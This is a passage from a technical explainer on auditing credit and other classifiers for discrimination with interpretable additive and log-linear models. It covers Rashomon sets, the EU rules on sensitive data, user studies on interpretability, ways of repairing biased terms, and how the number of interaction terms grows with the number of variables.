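The size of the risk depends on how the algorithm scores candidate terms. A method that scores a term by how much it would improve the current model can pass over A–Y in the loan example once the model includes the other two pairs. MAHGenTa, Enouen and Sugiyama's algorithm, scores a pair by its mutual information, which doesn't depend on the rest of the model, so a proxy doesn't lower a sensitive term's rank among the candidate pairs.

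Small groups are a bigger problem for MAHGenTa because mutual information is an average over the whole population. If a bank approves 60% of one half of its applicants and 40% of the other, the mutual information between group and loan is 0.020. If the approval rates stay at 60% and 40% but the disadvantaged group makes up only 1% of applicants, it is 0.0008, 25 times smaller. MAHGenTa could easily stop before adding a term with such a low score, however badly the bank treats that 1%. An auditor can avoid this by forcing the model to include every pair that contains a sensitive attribute, which adds only 13 pairs per attribute in the income data.

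### Examining many good models at once

Chang and colleagues compared a handful of fitting methods, but an auditor would ideally know how race affects the predictions of every good model. Researchers call the set of all models that fit almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to describe this set for additive classifiers that have no pair tables.

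They fix where each curve may have steps and collect the heights of all the steps in one list of numbers, ω. The models whose loss stays below a chosen limit then form a region with no dents or holes, and Zhong and colleagues fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside it:

(ω − c)ᵀ Q (ω − c) ≤ 1

where c is the centre of the ellipsoid and the matrix Q sets its shape. With this formula, a computer can quickly find the good models that rely on a variable most and least. If even the lowest value is well above zero, every good model of this kind uses the variable.

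In the loan example, every classifier within 1% of the best loss has a group coefficient between about 0.8 and 2.0, so all of them show the favouritism. With a margin of 6%, the range would include zero. On COMPAS, where leaving out race makes the model only 0.1% worse, even a margin of 1% would probably include models that don't use race.

Zhong and colleagues also use the set to check single features of a curve. In intensive-care data from 24,508 patients, the predicted risk of death dropped suddenly where PFratio, a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen, was about 330. Of 10,000 good models they sampled, 7,012 had a downward jump at that point, but some of the others had an upward one. They attribute this to the step covering only 0.012% of the patients, about three people.

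Chang and colleagues had found a drop at 332 in the same data but explained it differently. Doctors usually don't measure PFratio in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. That would put a large group of low-risk patients at one point, not three. The two papers may be describing neighbouring steps of the curve, but if an auditor had read only one of them, their view of whether the drop was real would have depended on which one.

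Several other kinds of model show the same disagreement. In genetics, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) finds that equally accurate models of one type disagree about which genes matter, and that the training settings an analyst tries affect which explanation gets reported. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes a mechanism to explain why boosted models rank their variables differently after retraining, and gives a diagnostic that detects the problem without repeated runs.

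An older test seems more reassuring, but it checked only which variables the models used. In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) trained 50 models of each type on varying parts of ten data sets. Linear models kept nearly the same variables each time, while decision trees were the least stable. The test counted a variable as used whenever its coefficient wasn't exactly zero, so two models could pass with very different coefficients for race.

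Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who advocate readable models, argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that the variety among near-best models lets people choose a fairer one without losing accuracy. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) uses COMPAS to show how this could work with models made of if-then rules. It samples the near-best models, measures how differently each one treats men and women, and searches for those that are both accurate and fair.

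A bank could also use the same freedom to pick a model in which the curve for race is flat but variables correlated with race carry its effect. An auditor should therefore ask how the bank chose its model and what the alternatives looked like.

### The attribute has to be in the data

None of these methods can show a term for a column missing from the data. If the bank never recorded its applicants' group, the loan model has no A–X or A–Y term, and the auditor can read only the link between neighbourhood and loan. A black-box audit that compares approval rates across groups needs the same information, so it has no advantage here.

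EU data-protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. Van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that Article 10 of the original Act obliges providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to examine their data sets for bias. Its fifth paragraph allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and added a broader Article 4a.

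Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys its scoring model from another company can therefore rely on it too. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
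- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities asked for the exception to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps that standard for everyone it covers. Under that text, the extension to deployers and other systems creates no duty to look for bias, so a bank that doesn't look for it doesn't break this particular rule.

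The ban on sharing the data is awkward for an outside auditor. The bank could fit a log-linear model itself and hand over only the terms, which contain no individual records. Article 4a doesn't mention fitted models, though, and a term estimated from 11 people might reveal something about them. Because the bank must delete the data, it may have to collect it again for the next audit.

The exception is also limited to detecting and correcting bias, so it doesn't cover everyday lending. A classifier with a group coefficient needs every new applicant's group as an input. A joint model that the bank uses only for audits doesn't, and neither does a classifier after the bank has deleted its group term.

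### Whether readers notice

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression on two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

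The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Participants saw ten practice apartments, then ten ordinary ones and two odd ones. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate for it was far too high because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the estimate less than those who could not. For the other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction, but those who saw the coefficients were further from the real price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, gave much the same results.

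People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output, but they were no better than others at noticing when it was wrong.

The model was wrong because it left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, which is an interaction between two variables. Its list of coefficients had no entry for this interaction, so participants could find the error only by noticing that the term was missing.

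The remaining experiments suggest why seeing the coefficients hindered participants. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients nearly disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment they were pricing.

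An auditor has to judge the model rather than a single apartment. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) come closer to this task. They trained an explainable boosting machine to predict hourly bicycle hire and deliberately weakened it by giving it too little data. Its average error rose from about 80 bicycles to about 130, and some of its curves became implausible, including one that showed more demand in strong wind.

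The 42 participants worked in jobs that involve decisions, such as marketing or operations. The researchers told them that the model was imperfect, showed them its curves, and let them practise with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong. Later, the participants answered eight questions, each with six possible answers, about where the model made large errors. They chose correctly about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about one answer in five.

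Half of the participants could ask a language-model assistant questions, and the others had a written list of questions and answers. The assistant made no significant difference (34% correct against 31%). Both groups predicted better than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles against 121, but they may have relied more on common sense about cycling than on the curves. The study is small and preliminary, and it had no black-box comparison group, so it can't show whether the curves helped.

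Neither study asked people to look for discrimination. Someone looking for it would at least know to start with the curve for race. The low scores are more worrying for problems nobody suspects, which reading all the terms is supposed to reveal.

### Trained auditors and automatic checks

Advocates can reply that auditors are experts who can take their time. Caruana's team, for example, found two suspicious patterns in the pneumonia model that the researchers of the 1990s had missed. But there was no comparison group, and nobody knows how many patterns the team overlooked. Experts can also disagree about the same curve, as the data scientists who tested GAM Changer did.

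Automatic checks are a better reply. A program can list every term that contains a sensitive attribute and rank the terms by size, without the lapses that fatigue and distraction cause in people. It can also flag what a person should look at, and the fourth apartment experiment is evidence that flagging helps.

Such a program would still need to separate real effects from noise. This is difficult for an explainable boosting machine because the theory is incomplete. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) notes that nobody knows how most boosting algorithms behave as the amount of data grows, though earlier work had established this for a randomised version. Zhong and colleagues' sampling method offers another check by counting how many good models share a pattern, but it doesn't cover pair tables.

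Pair tables also need checking, because a ranking of pairs by strength may depend on which other variables the bank included. In *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, Shree Charran and Das Mahapatra (2023) fitted explainable boosting machines to three sets of lending data. In two of them, a single variable appeared in all five strongest pairs. When another algorithm first removed redundant variables, the list of pairs changed, and the most frequent variable often appeared only two or three times.

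A program can also compare two models curve by curve. Kruschel and colleagues did this to decide which answers were correct, looking for the regions where the spoiled model differed most from one trained on all the data. The comparison found the errors directly, while people who studied the curves found at most a third of them. But it detects only errors caused by a shortage of data. It would not have caught the asthma pattern, because a model trained on more patients from the same hospitals would have learned it too.

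## Whether deleting a term removes the bias

Suppose the auditor has found the A–Y term of 0.69 in the loan model, and the bank agrees that it is favouritism. Enouen and Sugiyama say that such terms could be removed, and clinicians have edited terms in medical models, but neither measured whether a gap between two groups closed afterwards. In the loan example, deleting the term ends the direct favouritism, but about three-fifths of the gap in approval rates remains.

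### Three ways to stop using the group

The gap in the full model is 57.6 points. The bank can take the group out of its decisions by refitting, deleting or averaging.

The bank drops the group column and refits the classifier on neighbourhood alone. It had approved 24 + 3 = 27 of the 33 past applicants in neighbourhood 1, so the new classifier approves 81.8% there and 18.2% in neighbourhood 0. The factor for X = Y grows from 3 to 27/6 = 4.5. Since 28 of the 33 applicants in group 1 live in neighbourhood 1, the group's approval rate is (28 × 81.8% + 5 × 18.2%)/33 = 72.2%. Group 0's rate is 27.8%, leaving a gap of 44.4 points.

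The bank deletes the term by changing the factor for A = Y from 2 to 1 without refitting the model. The weights for approval and refusal in neighbourhood 1 are now 3 to 1 for everyone, so the approval rate is 75%, compared with 25% in neighbourhood 0. The gap in approval rates between the two groups defined by A is 34.8 points.

To average, the bank runs the full model twice for each applicant, once as a member of each group, and weights the two predictions by the groups' shares of all applicants. This gives (85.7% + 60.0%)/2 = 72.9% in neighbourhood 1 and 27.1% in neighbourhood 0. The gap is 31.9 points.

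| Repair | Approved in neighbourhood 1 | Approved in neighbourhood 0 | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap in points | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% or 60.0% | 40.0% or 14.3% | 78.8% | 21.2% | 57.6 | 0.450 |
| Refit without group | 81.8% | 18.2% | 72.2% | 27.8% | 44.4 | 0.474 |
| Delete A–Y | 75.0% | 25.0% | 67.4% | 32.6% | 34.8 | 0.487 |
| Average over groups | 72.9% | 27.1% | 65.9% | 34.1% | 31.9 | 0.496 |

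A successful repair has to raise the loss, because it no longer reproduces the favouritism in the bank's past decisions.

Deletion and averaging differ because they take the midpoint on different scales. An applicant in neighbourhood 1 has odds of 6 if they belong to group 1 and 1.5 if they belong to group 0. Deleting the term leaves the midpoint of the two log-odds, which corresponds to odds of 3, or a probability of 75%. Averaging takes the midpoint of the two probabilities.

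This holds only if the deleted term is centred. Deleting 1.39·A from the formula −1.79 + 2.20·X + 1.39·A treats every applicant as a member of group 0. The gap is then 31.9 points, but the bank approves only 37.1% of all applicants instead of 50% and would have to raise the intercept to lend as much as before.

The effect of the repairs also depends on how the bank uses the probabilities. If it approves everyone with a predicted probability above 50%, the original model and all three repaired versions approve everyone in neighbourhood 1 and refuse everyone in neighbourhood 0. The repairs then change no decisions, and the gap is 69.7 points in every version.

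### Two different aims

After the deletion, two applicants from the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval whatever their group. This holds whenever no remaining term contains both A and Y, because the odds of approval then depend only on the other variables. At the second bank, deleting A–Y alone would not be enough, because the model also has an A–X–Y term.

Equalizing approval rates across the groups is a separate aim, and US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes disparate treatment as using a protected attribute or a proxy for it in a decision, and disparate impact as a neutral-looking process that produces different outcomes for different groups. Deleting the term addresses the direct form of disparate treatment, but the repaired loan model's approval ratio is 32.6 to 67.4, or 48%, which falls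 far short of the 80% rule of thumb for disparate impact.

### What else the deletion changes

In the joint model, editing one term also changes relationships the auditor did not mean to change. Without the A–Y factor, the weight is 12 when all three variables agree, 4 when only A and X agree, 3 when only X and Y agree, and 1 when only A and Y agree. The next table compares how often each pair of variables agrees.

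| Pair | Fitted model | After deletion | After refitting without A–Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group and neighbourhood | 84.8% | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| Neighbourhood and loan | 81.8% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| Group and loan | 78.8% | 65.0% | 72.2% |

Group and neighbourhood match less often after the deletion, although the A–X term is unchanged. In the fitted model, both variables tend to match the loan decision, which makes them match each other slightly more often. Deleting A–Y removes that indirect connection. Refitting restores the first two rows to their true values, but only by raising the factor for A = X to 5.6 and the factor for X = Y to 4.5, so the bank cannot both keep the neighbourhood factor and match the data.

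An auditor who reads the new gap off the edited joint model gets 65 − 35 = 30 points, not 34.8. The 30-point figure is wrong for the bank's actual applicants, who live among their own group more often than people in the edited model do.

Deleting the A–X term as well makes this error much worse. In the edited model, group and neighbourhood are unrelated, so it predicts no gap. The real gap stays at 34.8 points, because the approval rates are still 75% in one neighbourhood and 25% in the other, and the applicants have not moved. To forecast the effect of an edit, the auditor has to run the edited classifier on real applicants.

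### Why refitting strengthens the proxy

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, explain the difference between deletion and refitting with a small model of interest rates. Loan clerks charge a base rate, minus an amount for the applicant's salary, minus an amount for being white. The clerks ignore postcode, but it correlates with race. If an analyst drops race before fitting, the model gives a discount to postcodes where white people live, and the discount grows with the correlation. If the analyst instead fits the full model and then removes the race term, postcode gets no discount.

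In that example, deletion also closes the gap between the groups, because salary is unrelated to race and the postcode has no effect of its own. In the loan example, the 34.8-point gap remains because neighbourhood has its own factor of 3.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, call the method "train then mask" and give a criterion for judging it. Suppose two applicants belong to the same group, but one has a higher income and the other comes from a favoured neighbourhood. The most accurate classifier, which has group as an input, might rank the higher earner first. A classifier trained without group gives extra weight to neighbourhood and may reverse the order, even though group cannot explain any difference between two members of the same group. Ghili and colleagues treat such a reversal as a sign of hidden discrimination.

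They prove that, for a large family of classifiers, setting everyone's group to 0 in the full classifier and shifting the cut-off gives the same decisions as the most accurate classifier that avoids both reversals and direct use of the group. Logistic regression without interaction terms belongs to this family. A classifier in which group changes the effect of another input, as it does at the second bank, does not in general belong to it.

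Regulators use the same logic to detect proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test that fits a model, adds race, and checks whether the other coefficients shift. The US Federal Trade Commission applied this reasoning in 2007 to credit-based scores in car insurance. In the loan example, adding group lowers the coefficient of neighbourhood by 0.81, which is the part that stood in for group. A weaker test measures only how well the other variables predict the sensitive attribute. Neighbourhood predicts group correctly for 84.8% of applicants, so it could act as a proxy, but that figure doesn't measure how much a particular model uses it as one.

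In practice, according to Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, lenders typically remove a variable once they have identified it as a proxy. That would close the gap in the loan example, but only because the bank would then approve half of the applicants at random. Sharma proposes a stricter way to identify proxies. It flags a variable if, for some range of its values, the share of a group reaches

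T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence the lender is willing to tolerate. Living in neighbourhood 1 is evidence of strength 28/5 = 5.6 for belonging to group 1. For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, evidence of the same strength would raise its share to only 14.8%. A lender that used a fixed cut-off such as 95% for every group would therefore hardly ever find a proxy for a small minority. Sharma's method then adjusts the flagged variable so that it reveals less about the group, and in tests on artificial and public data the adjusted variable still predicted better than leaving it out.

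Keeping the attribute during training also has legal support. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) recommends training a hiring model with data on race but hiding race when the employer uses the model, as a compromise between hiding race throughout and a strategy that appears to violate US employment law.

Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, doubts that masking works any better, because it assumes that training has separated the effect of the group from everything else. Gillis predicted loan defaults from US mortgage data and German credit data with the lasso, a regression method that penalises coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The weights on race and sex varied from model to model, and after masking, the models produced meaningfully different outcomes.

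In the loan example, the classifiers within 1% of the best loss have group coefficients from about 0.8 to 2.0. Deleting the coefficient leaves a gap of about 39 points if it was 0.8 and about 31 points if it was 2.0. Two banks with the same records and almost equally good models could both follow the rule correctly and end up with gaps that differ by about eight points.

### The averaging method from insurance

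Actuaries have worked out the averaging repair in the most detail. EU law forbids insurers to use gender in setting prices, so they need a price that depends on neither gender nor a proxy for it. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, compare three prices. Let x be the permitted variables, d the protected attribute and Y the claim. The best estimate uses everything:

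μ(x, d) = E[Y | x, d]

An insurer that ignores the attribute charges

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P(d | x), summed over the values of d

and the discrimination-free price is

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P*(d), summed over the values of d

where P* is usually the attribute's distribution among all customers. The last two formulas differ only in the weights. In neighbourhood 1, 84.8% of applicants belong to group 1, so a bank that ignores the group arrives at 0.848 × 85.7% + 0.152 × 60.0% = 81.8%, the result of refitting. Its prediction contains a guess about the applicant's group. With equal weights for the two groups, the guess disappears and the result is 72.9%.

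The method works with any model that accepts the attribute as an input, including a neural network. This somewhat weakens the advocates' case, because an auditor can remove the direct effect of the group without a readable A–Y term, by running a black box on each applicant once per group. A readable model still makes it easier to see what the repair removed.

Averaging requires the attribute for training, and many insurers don't have it. Lindholm and colleagues therefore built a neural network that produces one price for each value of the attribute and learns to predict the attribute where it is missing. On artificial data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when the attribute data was complete, and much more accurate when large parts of it were missing.

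Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, consider an insurer that may not see the attribute. The insurer sends its other data, possibly transformed, to a trusted third party that holds a version of the attribute with random noise added to protect each customer. The third party estimates one pricing function per group and returns the average. The method works whether or not the noise rate is known.

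Correcting for noise in the group records matters a good deal. Suppose a random 20% of the loan applicants have the wrong group on record. In neighbourhood 1, the approval rates by recorded group are then 84.6% and 75.0%, instead of the true 85.7% and 60.0%. A bank that averaged the recorded rates without correcting them would approve 79.8% of applicants there, and the gap would be about 42 points, nearly as large as the 44.4 points from refitting. If the bank knows the error rate, it can solve for the true rates.

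Zhang and colleagues' approach might also help with the EU rules on sensitive data, though their ban on giving other parties access to the data could prevent this. No version of averaging protects a group that the model describes badly. Lindholm and colleagues point out that their definition takes the fitted model as given, so it does not correct errors caused by too little data on some customers.

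### Whether the remaining gap is bias

Many actuaries would say that a gap of 31.9 or 34.8 points need not be discrimination. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the expected claim depends on only one permitted variable, and the protected attribute adds no information about claims. Among the company's customers, the attribute happens to have a correlation of 0.1 with that variable. The natural price uses the variable and ignores the attribute, which the paper describes as uncontroversial. But this price fails all three common tests of group fairness, which require groups to have equal distributions of prices, equal distributions of prices among people with the same claims, or equal claims among people with the same price.

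This company would have to charge everyone the same to satisfy the first test, but a competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could keep using the variable. Lindholm and colleagues think a rule with that effect would distort the market.

The law often accepts a gap between groups if there is a good enough explanation for it. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to departments that admitted fewer people. The process was judged legal. US law calls such a justification business necessity. Lenders make similar judgements about individual variables. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but Sharma reports broad agreement that using them is acceptable.

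A variable can also have a real effect on the outcome and still pass on an injustice. Banks once refused loans to whole districts because of who lived there, a practice called redlining, and the loan data don't show whether redlining contributed to the factor of 3 for neighbourhood. Deletion and averaging both leave that factor unchanged. Grabowicz and colleagues accept that discrimination may have affected a permitted variable, and suggest removing the attribute's influence first from that variable and then from the decision.

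The loan model can't settle the dispute, because Y records whether the bank approved a loan, not whether the customer repaid it. To claim business necessity, the bank would need to show that neighbourhood predicts repayment. Even then, closing the gap would usually make decisions less accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who conclude that the only way to avoid systematic disadvantage in such cases is to "reduce the overall accuracy of all determinations".

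### Equal rates by constraint

A bank that wants equal approval rates has to impose them as a constraint and adjust the terms to fit, because setting a term to zero won't produce them. Multiplying the weight of every combination with A = Y by 0.63 and every other weight by 2.36 gives the distribution closest to the loan data (by KL divergence) among those in which group and loan are independent. This changes the A–Y factor from 2 to 0.54 and the term from +0.69 to −0.62. In neighbourhood 1, the repaired model approves 61.8% of group 1 and 84.8% of group 0. It explicitly favours group 0 to offset the advantage that group 1 gets from its neighbourhood, so it achieves equal overall rates but no longer meets the aim of not using the group.

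The repaired rule still leaves a gap of 9.4 points among the real applicants. Like deletion, the repair weakens the link between group and neighbourhood in the model, here to 74.7%, without weakening it in the city.

Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2020), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, apply this idea to whole data sets. Their method has four steps:

1. Reweight the records so that the groups have equal total weight and equal outcome rates.
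2. Mix the result, half and half in their tests, with a uniform distribution over all possible combinations.
3. Find the distribution closest to this mixture in which single columns have chosen averages, for example half women and half men.
4. Draw artificial records from it and train an ordinary classifier on them.

The solution in step 3 has the form p(x) = q(x) · exp(Σ λᵢxᵢ)/Z, where q is the mixture. This maximum-entropy distribution resembles a log-linear model, but its only adjustable terms are main effects. All interactions are in q, which is a weighted list of records plus a constant, so an auditor can't look up a biased term.

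In the loan example, every column is already split evenly, so step 3 changes nothing. A classifier trained on the result with both inputs leaves an 8.4-point gap among the real applicants. The uniform half of the mixture also pulls all approval rates towards 50%.

Celis and colleagues trained decision trees on the artificial records and tested them on original records. The next table shows, for two versions of the method, the ratio between the groups' rates of the predicted outcome. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

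| Data and sensitive attribute | Ratio, original data | Ratio, repaired data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, repaired data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.36 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76–0.77 |
| COMPAS with few columns, gender | 0.72 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.66 | 0.64–0.65 |
| COMPAS with few columns, race | 0.75 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| COMPAS with 19 columns, gender | 0.73 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
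| COMPAS with 19 columns, race | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.63–0.64 |

These are large improvements in the ratio, and all of them pass the 80% rule. Celis and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. But on the Adult data, always guessing the lower income is right about 76% of the time, so the repaired classifiers have lost nearly all of their advantage over a constant guess. The test also used only a few columns, which is why even the unrepaired classifier is well below the 85% accuracy that other models reach on these records. The method's mathematical guarantee is also weak on Adult, since it only ensures a ratio of at least 0.23 in the artificial data, although the observed ratio was far higher.

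In *Data Preprocessing to Mitigate Bias with Boosted Fair Mollifiers*, Soen, Husain and Nock (2020) wanted a repaired distribution that stays closer to the data and has terms people can read. They start from a distribution with groups of equal size. In each round, they train a decision tree to distinguish real records from those generated by the current model, then raise the probability of combinations the tree classifies as real. In one version, the step size halves each round, which keeps the ratio of the group sizes above a chosen limit no matter how long training runs.

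The logarithm of the resulting distribution is the logarithm of the starting distribution plus a weighted sum of trees, and each tree shows which columns move the model away from equal groups. On COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the first tree split on race. Soen and colleagues took this to suggest that race and sex should be considered together.

But balancing the group sizes did not equalize outcomes. On the Adult data, the ratio of women to men rose from 0.496 to 0.949, while the ratio of their rates of high income hardly changed, from 0.360 to 0.378. On COMPAS with race, the group sizes became almost equal, but the outcome ratio fell from 0.747 to 0.486. Most of that fall was already present in the starting distribution. The fall is odd because changing the sizes of the groups should not affect the outcome rate within each, so part of it may come from how the study measured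 the ratio.

The method stayed close to the data, with a divergence of 0.089 on Adult test records, against 0.483 and 0.901 for two versions of Celis and colleagues' method. It could also target outcomes, although the reported tests balanced only the groups. Soen and colleagues prove that if every combination of group and outcome has a share at least τ times that of any other, the ratio of outcome rates between groups is at least τ².

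### Keeping the rest of the world fixed

Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Demographic Parity*, address the problem that bias returns when a repaired model is applied to real people. They look for the distribution that is closest to the data while meeting three conditions. The outcome must be independent of the sensitive attributes, the link between the outcome and the other variables must not change, and neither must the link between the sensitive attributes and the other variables. The last condition stops the repair from assigning people to different neighbourhoods.

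They find the solution by iterative proportional fitting, a classic method for log-linear models. It rescales the table to meet the first condition, then the second, then the third, and repeats these steps until the table stops changing.

They tested the conditions on US wage records. In the 1981 data, slightly under half of white men earned up to $20 an hour, compared with more than 90% of Hispanic women. A model that satisfied only the independence condition reduced the differences, but some of them returned when it made predictions for new records. A model that satisfied all three conditions removed the systematic differences and captured the link between wages and the permitted variables about as accurately as the unrepaired model.

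The results on the Adult data were similar. Loukas and Chung trained random forests on artificial records and compared the predictions for white men with those for three other groups defined by race and gender. Without a repair, the forests predicted high income for each of the three groups at less than 80% of the rate for white men. Imposing independence alone left part of this disparity, and imposing all three conditions removed it to within ordinary prediction error. They did not test the method on COMPAS.

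The three conditions can contradict each other, and in the loan example they do. Group matches neighbourhood for 28 of 33 applicants, and neighbourhood matches the loan decision for 27 of 33. Group and decision differ only when exactly one of these matches fails, so they can differ for at most 5 + 6 = 11 of 33 applicants, or 33.3%. Independence requires them to differ for 50%. Loukas and Chung's argument that a solution always exists fails because it assumes that the original data satisfy the equations, and biased data violate the independence condition.

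The bank could drop the condition on neighbourhood and loan. Under the closest distribution that keeps people where they live, the bank would then approve, in neighbourhood 1, 56.7% of group 1 and 87.3% of group 0. The gap among the real applicants is zero, but neighbourhood and decision match in 61.3% of cases instead of 81.8%. If two groups live far enough apart, the bank can equalise their approval rates only if it stops relying on neighbourhood or treats neighbours differently.

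### Foundation models that recover the attribute

Another family of repairs changes the input columns before they reach the model. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested one such repair, correlation removal, which shifts each column until its correlation with the sensitive attribute is zero. They then used two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, to predict the attribute from the shifted columns.

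On US census income data, TabPFN identified the attribute correctly for 77.2% of people before the filtering and 100% afterwards. TabICL's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.9%, and the results on seven other data sets were just as clear.

In the loan example, a filter meant to hide group membership can reveal it. Correlation removal subtracts 0.35 from the neighbourhood value of everyone in group 1 and adds 0.35 for everyone in group 0, so the values become 0.65 and −0.35 for group 1, and 1.35 and 0.35 for group 0. The correlation with group is now zero, so a linear model can't use the column as a proxy. But all four values are different, so a flexible model can identify the group from any of them.

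This made the income predictions less fair, raising the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.14 to 0.26. When Kenfack and colleagues filtered the training data but not the new cases, TabPFN correctly predicted the attribute for just 53.8% of people, and the income predictions were fairer than with no repair.

Their best method keeps all the information in the columns and selects training examples for which a separate model can't predict the person's group. On the Adult data, this cut TabPFN's gap in positive predictions from 17.0 points to 5.5 and lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 82.1%.

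A deleted term cannot come back in this way while the bank keeps the edited model, because the model is not trained further. The protection ends if the bank later trains a new model on the same past decisions without the group column. Even without a leaking filter, TabPFN could identify the sensitive attribute from the other columns for 64% to 91% of people, depending on the data set.

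## Whether terms stay readable in large and layered models

The loan model has three terms, so an auditor can read them all in a minute. A model of the income data could have thousands, and images and texts have far more variables than the income data. Models with hidden units also contain interaction terms that nobody wrote down. All these terms have exact values, but they can be hard to calculate and even harder to interpret.

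### Counting the terms

A model can have one term for every group of its variables. The totals below include the main effects, which are the terms for single variables.

| Variables | Pairs | Groups of three | All possible terms | Terms that contain a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (loan example) | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 14 (income data) | 91 | 364 | 16,383 | 4,096 |
| 23 (mushroom data) | 253 | 1,771 | 8,388,607 | 2,097,152 |
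| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 3 × 10³⁰⁰ |

The last column matters for deletion because removing a pair term from a hierarchical model also requires removing every larger term that contains the pair. Deleting gender–income from a complete model of the income data therefore removes 4,096 terms, the pair itself and 4,095 larger ones. An auditor who wants the income classifier to stop using gender has to delete all of them anyway, since any remaining term with both variables would let gender affect the prediction. In a model that stops at groups of three, the auditor has to delete only 13 terms, the pair and one group of three for each of the other 12 columns in the data.

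The number of terms is less of a problem if the auditor has a specific question. Among 1,000 variables, one pair term and 998 three-variable terms contain both group and loan, and a program can list these 999 terms immediately. But the best argument for readable models was that a reader may find problems nobody suspected. Caruana's team found such problems by reading a model with 56 terms, but nobody can read 166 million.

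### Leaving out the larger terms

The simplest way to keep a model short is to stop at pairs, but this changes the pair terms. Beentjes and Khamseh (2020), in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, consider two yes/no variables with a pair term J₁₂ and a three-variable term J₁₂₃ that links them to a third. A model without three-variable terms reports their pair term as

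J₁₂ + J₁₂₃ × (average of the third variable)

For the second bank, which favours a different group in each neighbourhood, this gives −1.39 + 2.77 × 0.8 = 0.83. Refitting the model without the three-variable term gives 0.81, so the formula is a good approximation here. Beentjes and Khamseh are most concerned about the case where J₁₂ is zero, because the shortened model then shows a pair interaction that doesn't exist.

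Analysts who do allow larger terms need a rule for which ones to consider. Under strong heredity, a group of variables qualifies only if the model already contains all its subgroups with one variable fewer. Under weak heredity, some of these subgroups are enough. Enouen and Sugiyama compared four versions of the rule for their algorithm, MAHGenTa, on the first ten columns of the mushroom data, where they could calculate everything exactly. They measured error as divergence from validation data.

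| Share of subgroups required | Pairs required for a group of three | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 of 3 | 0.2359 |
| 50% | 2 of 3 | 0.2466 |
| All but one | 2 of 3 | 0.2445 |
| All (strong heredity) | 3 of 3 | 0.2555 |

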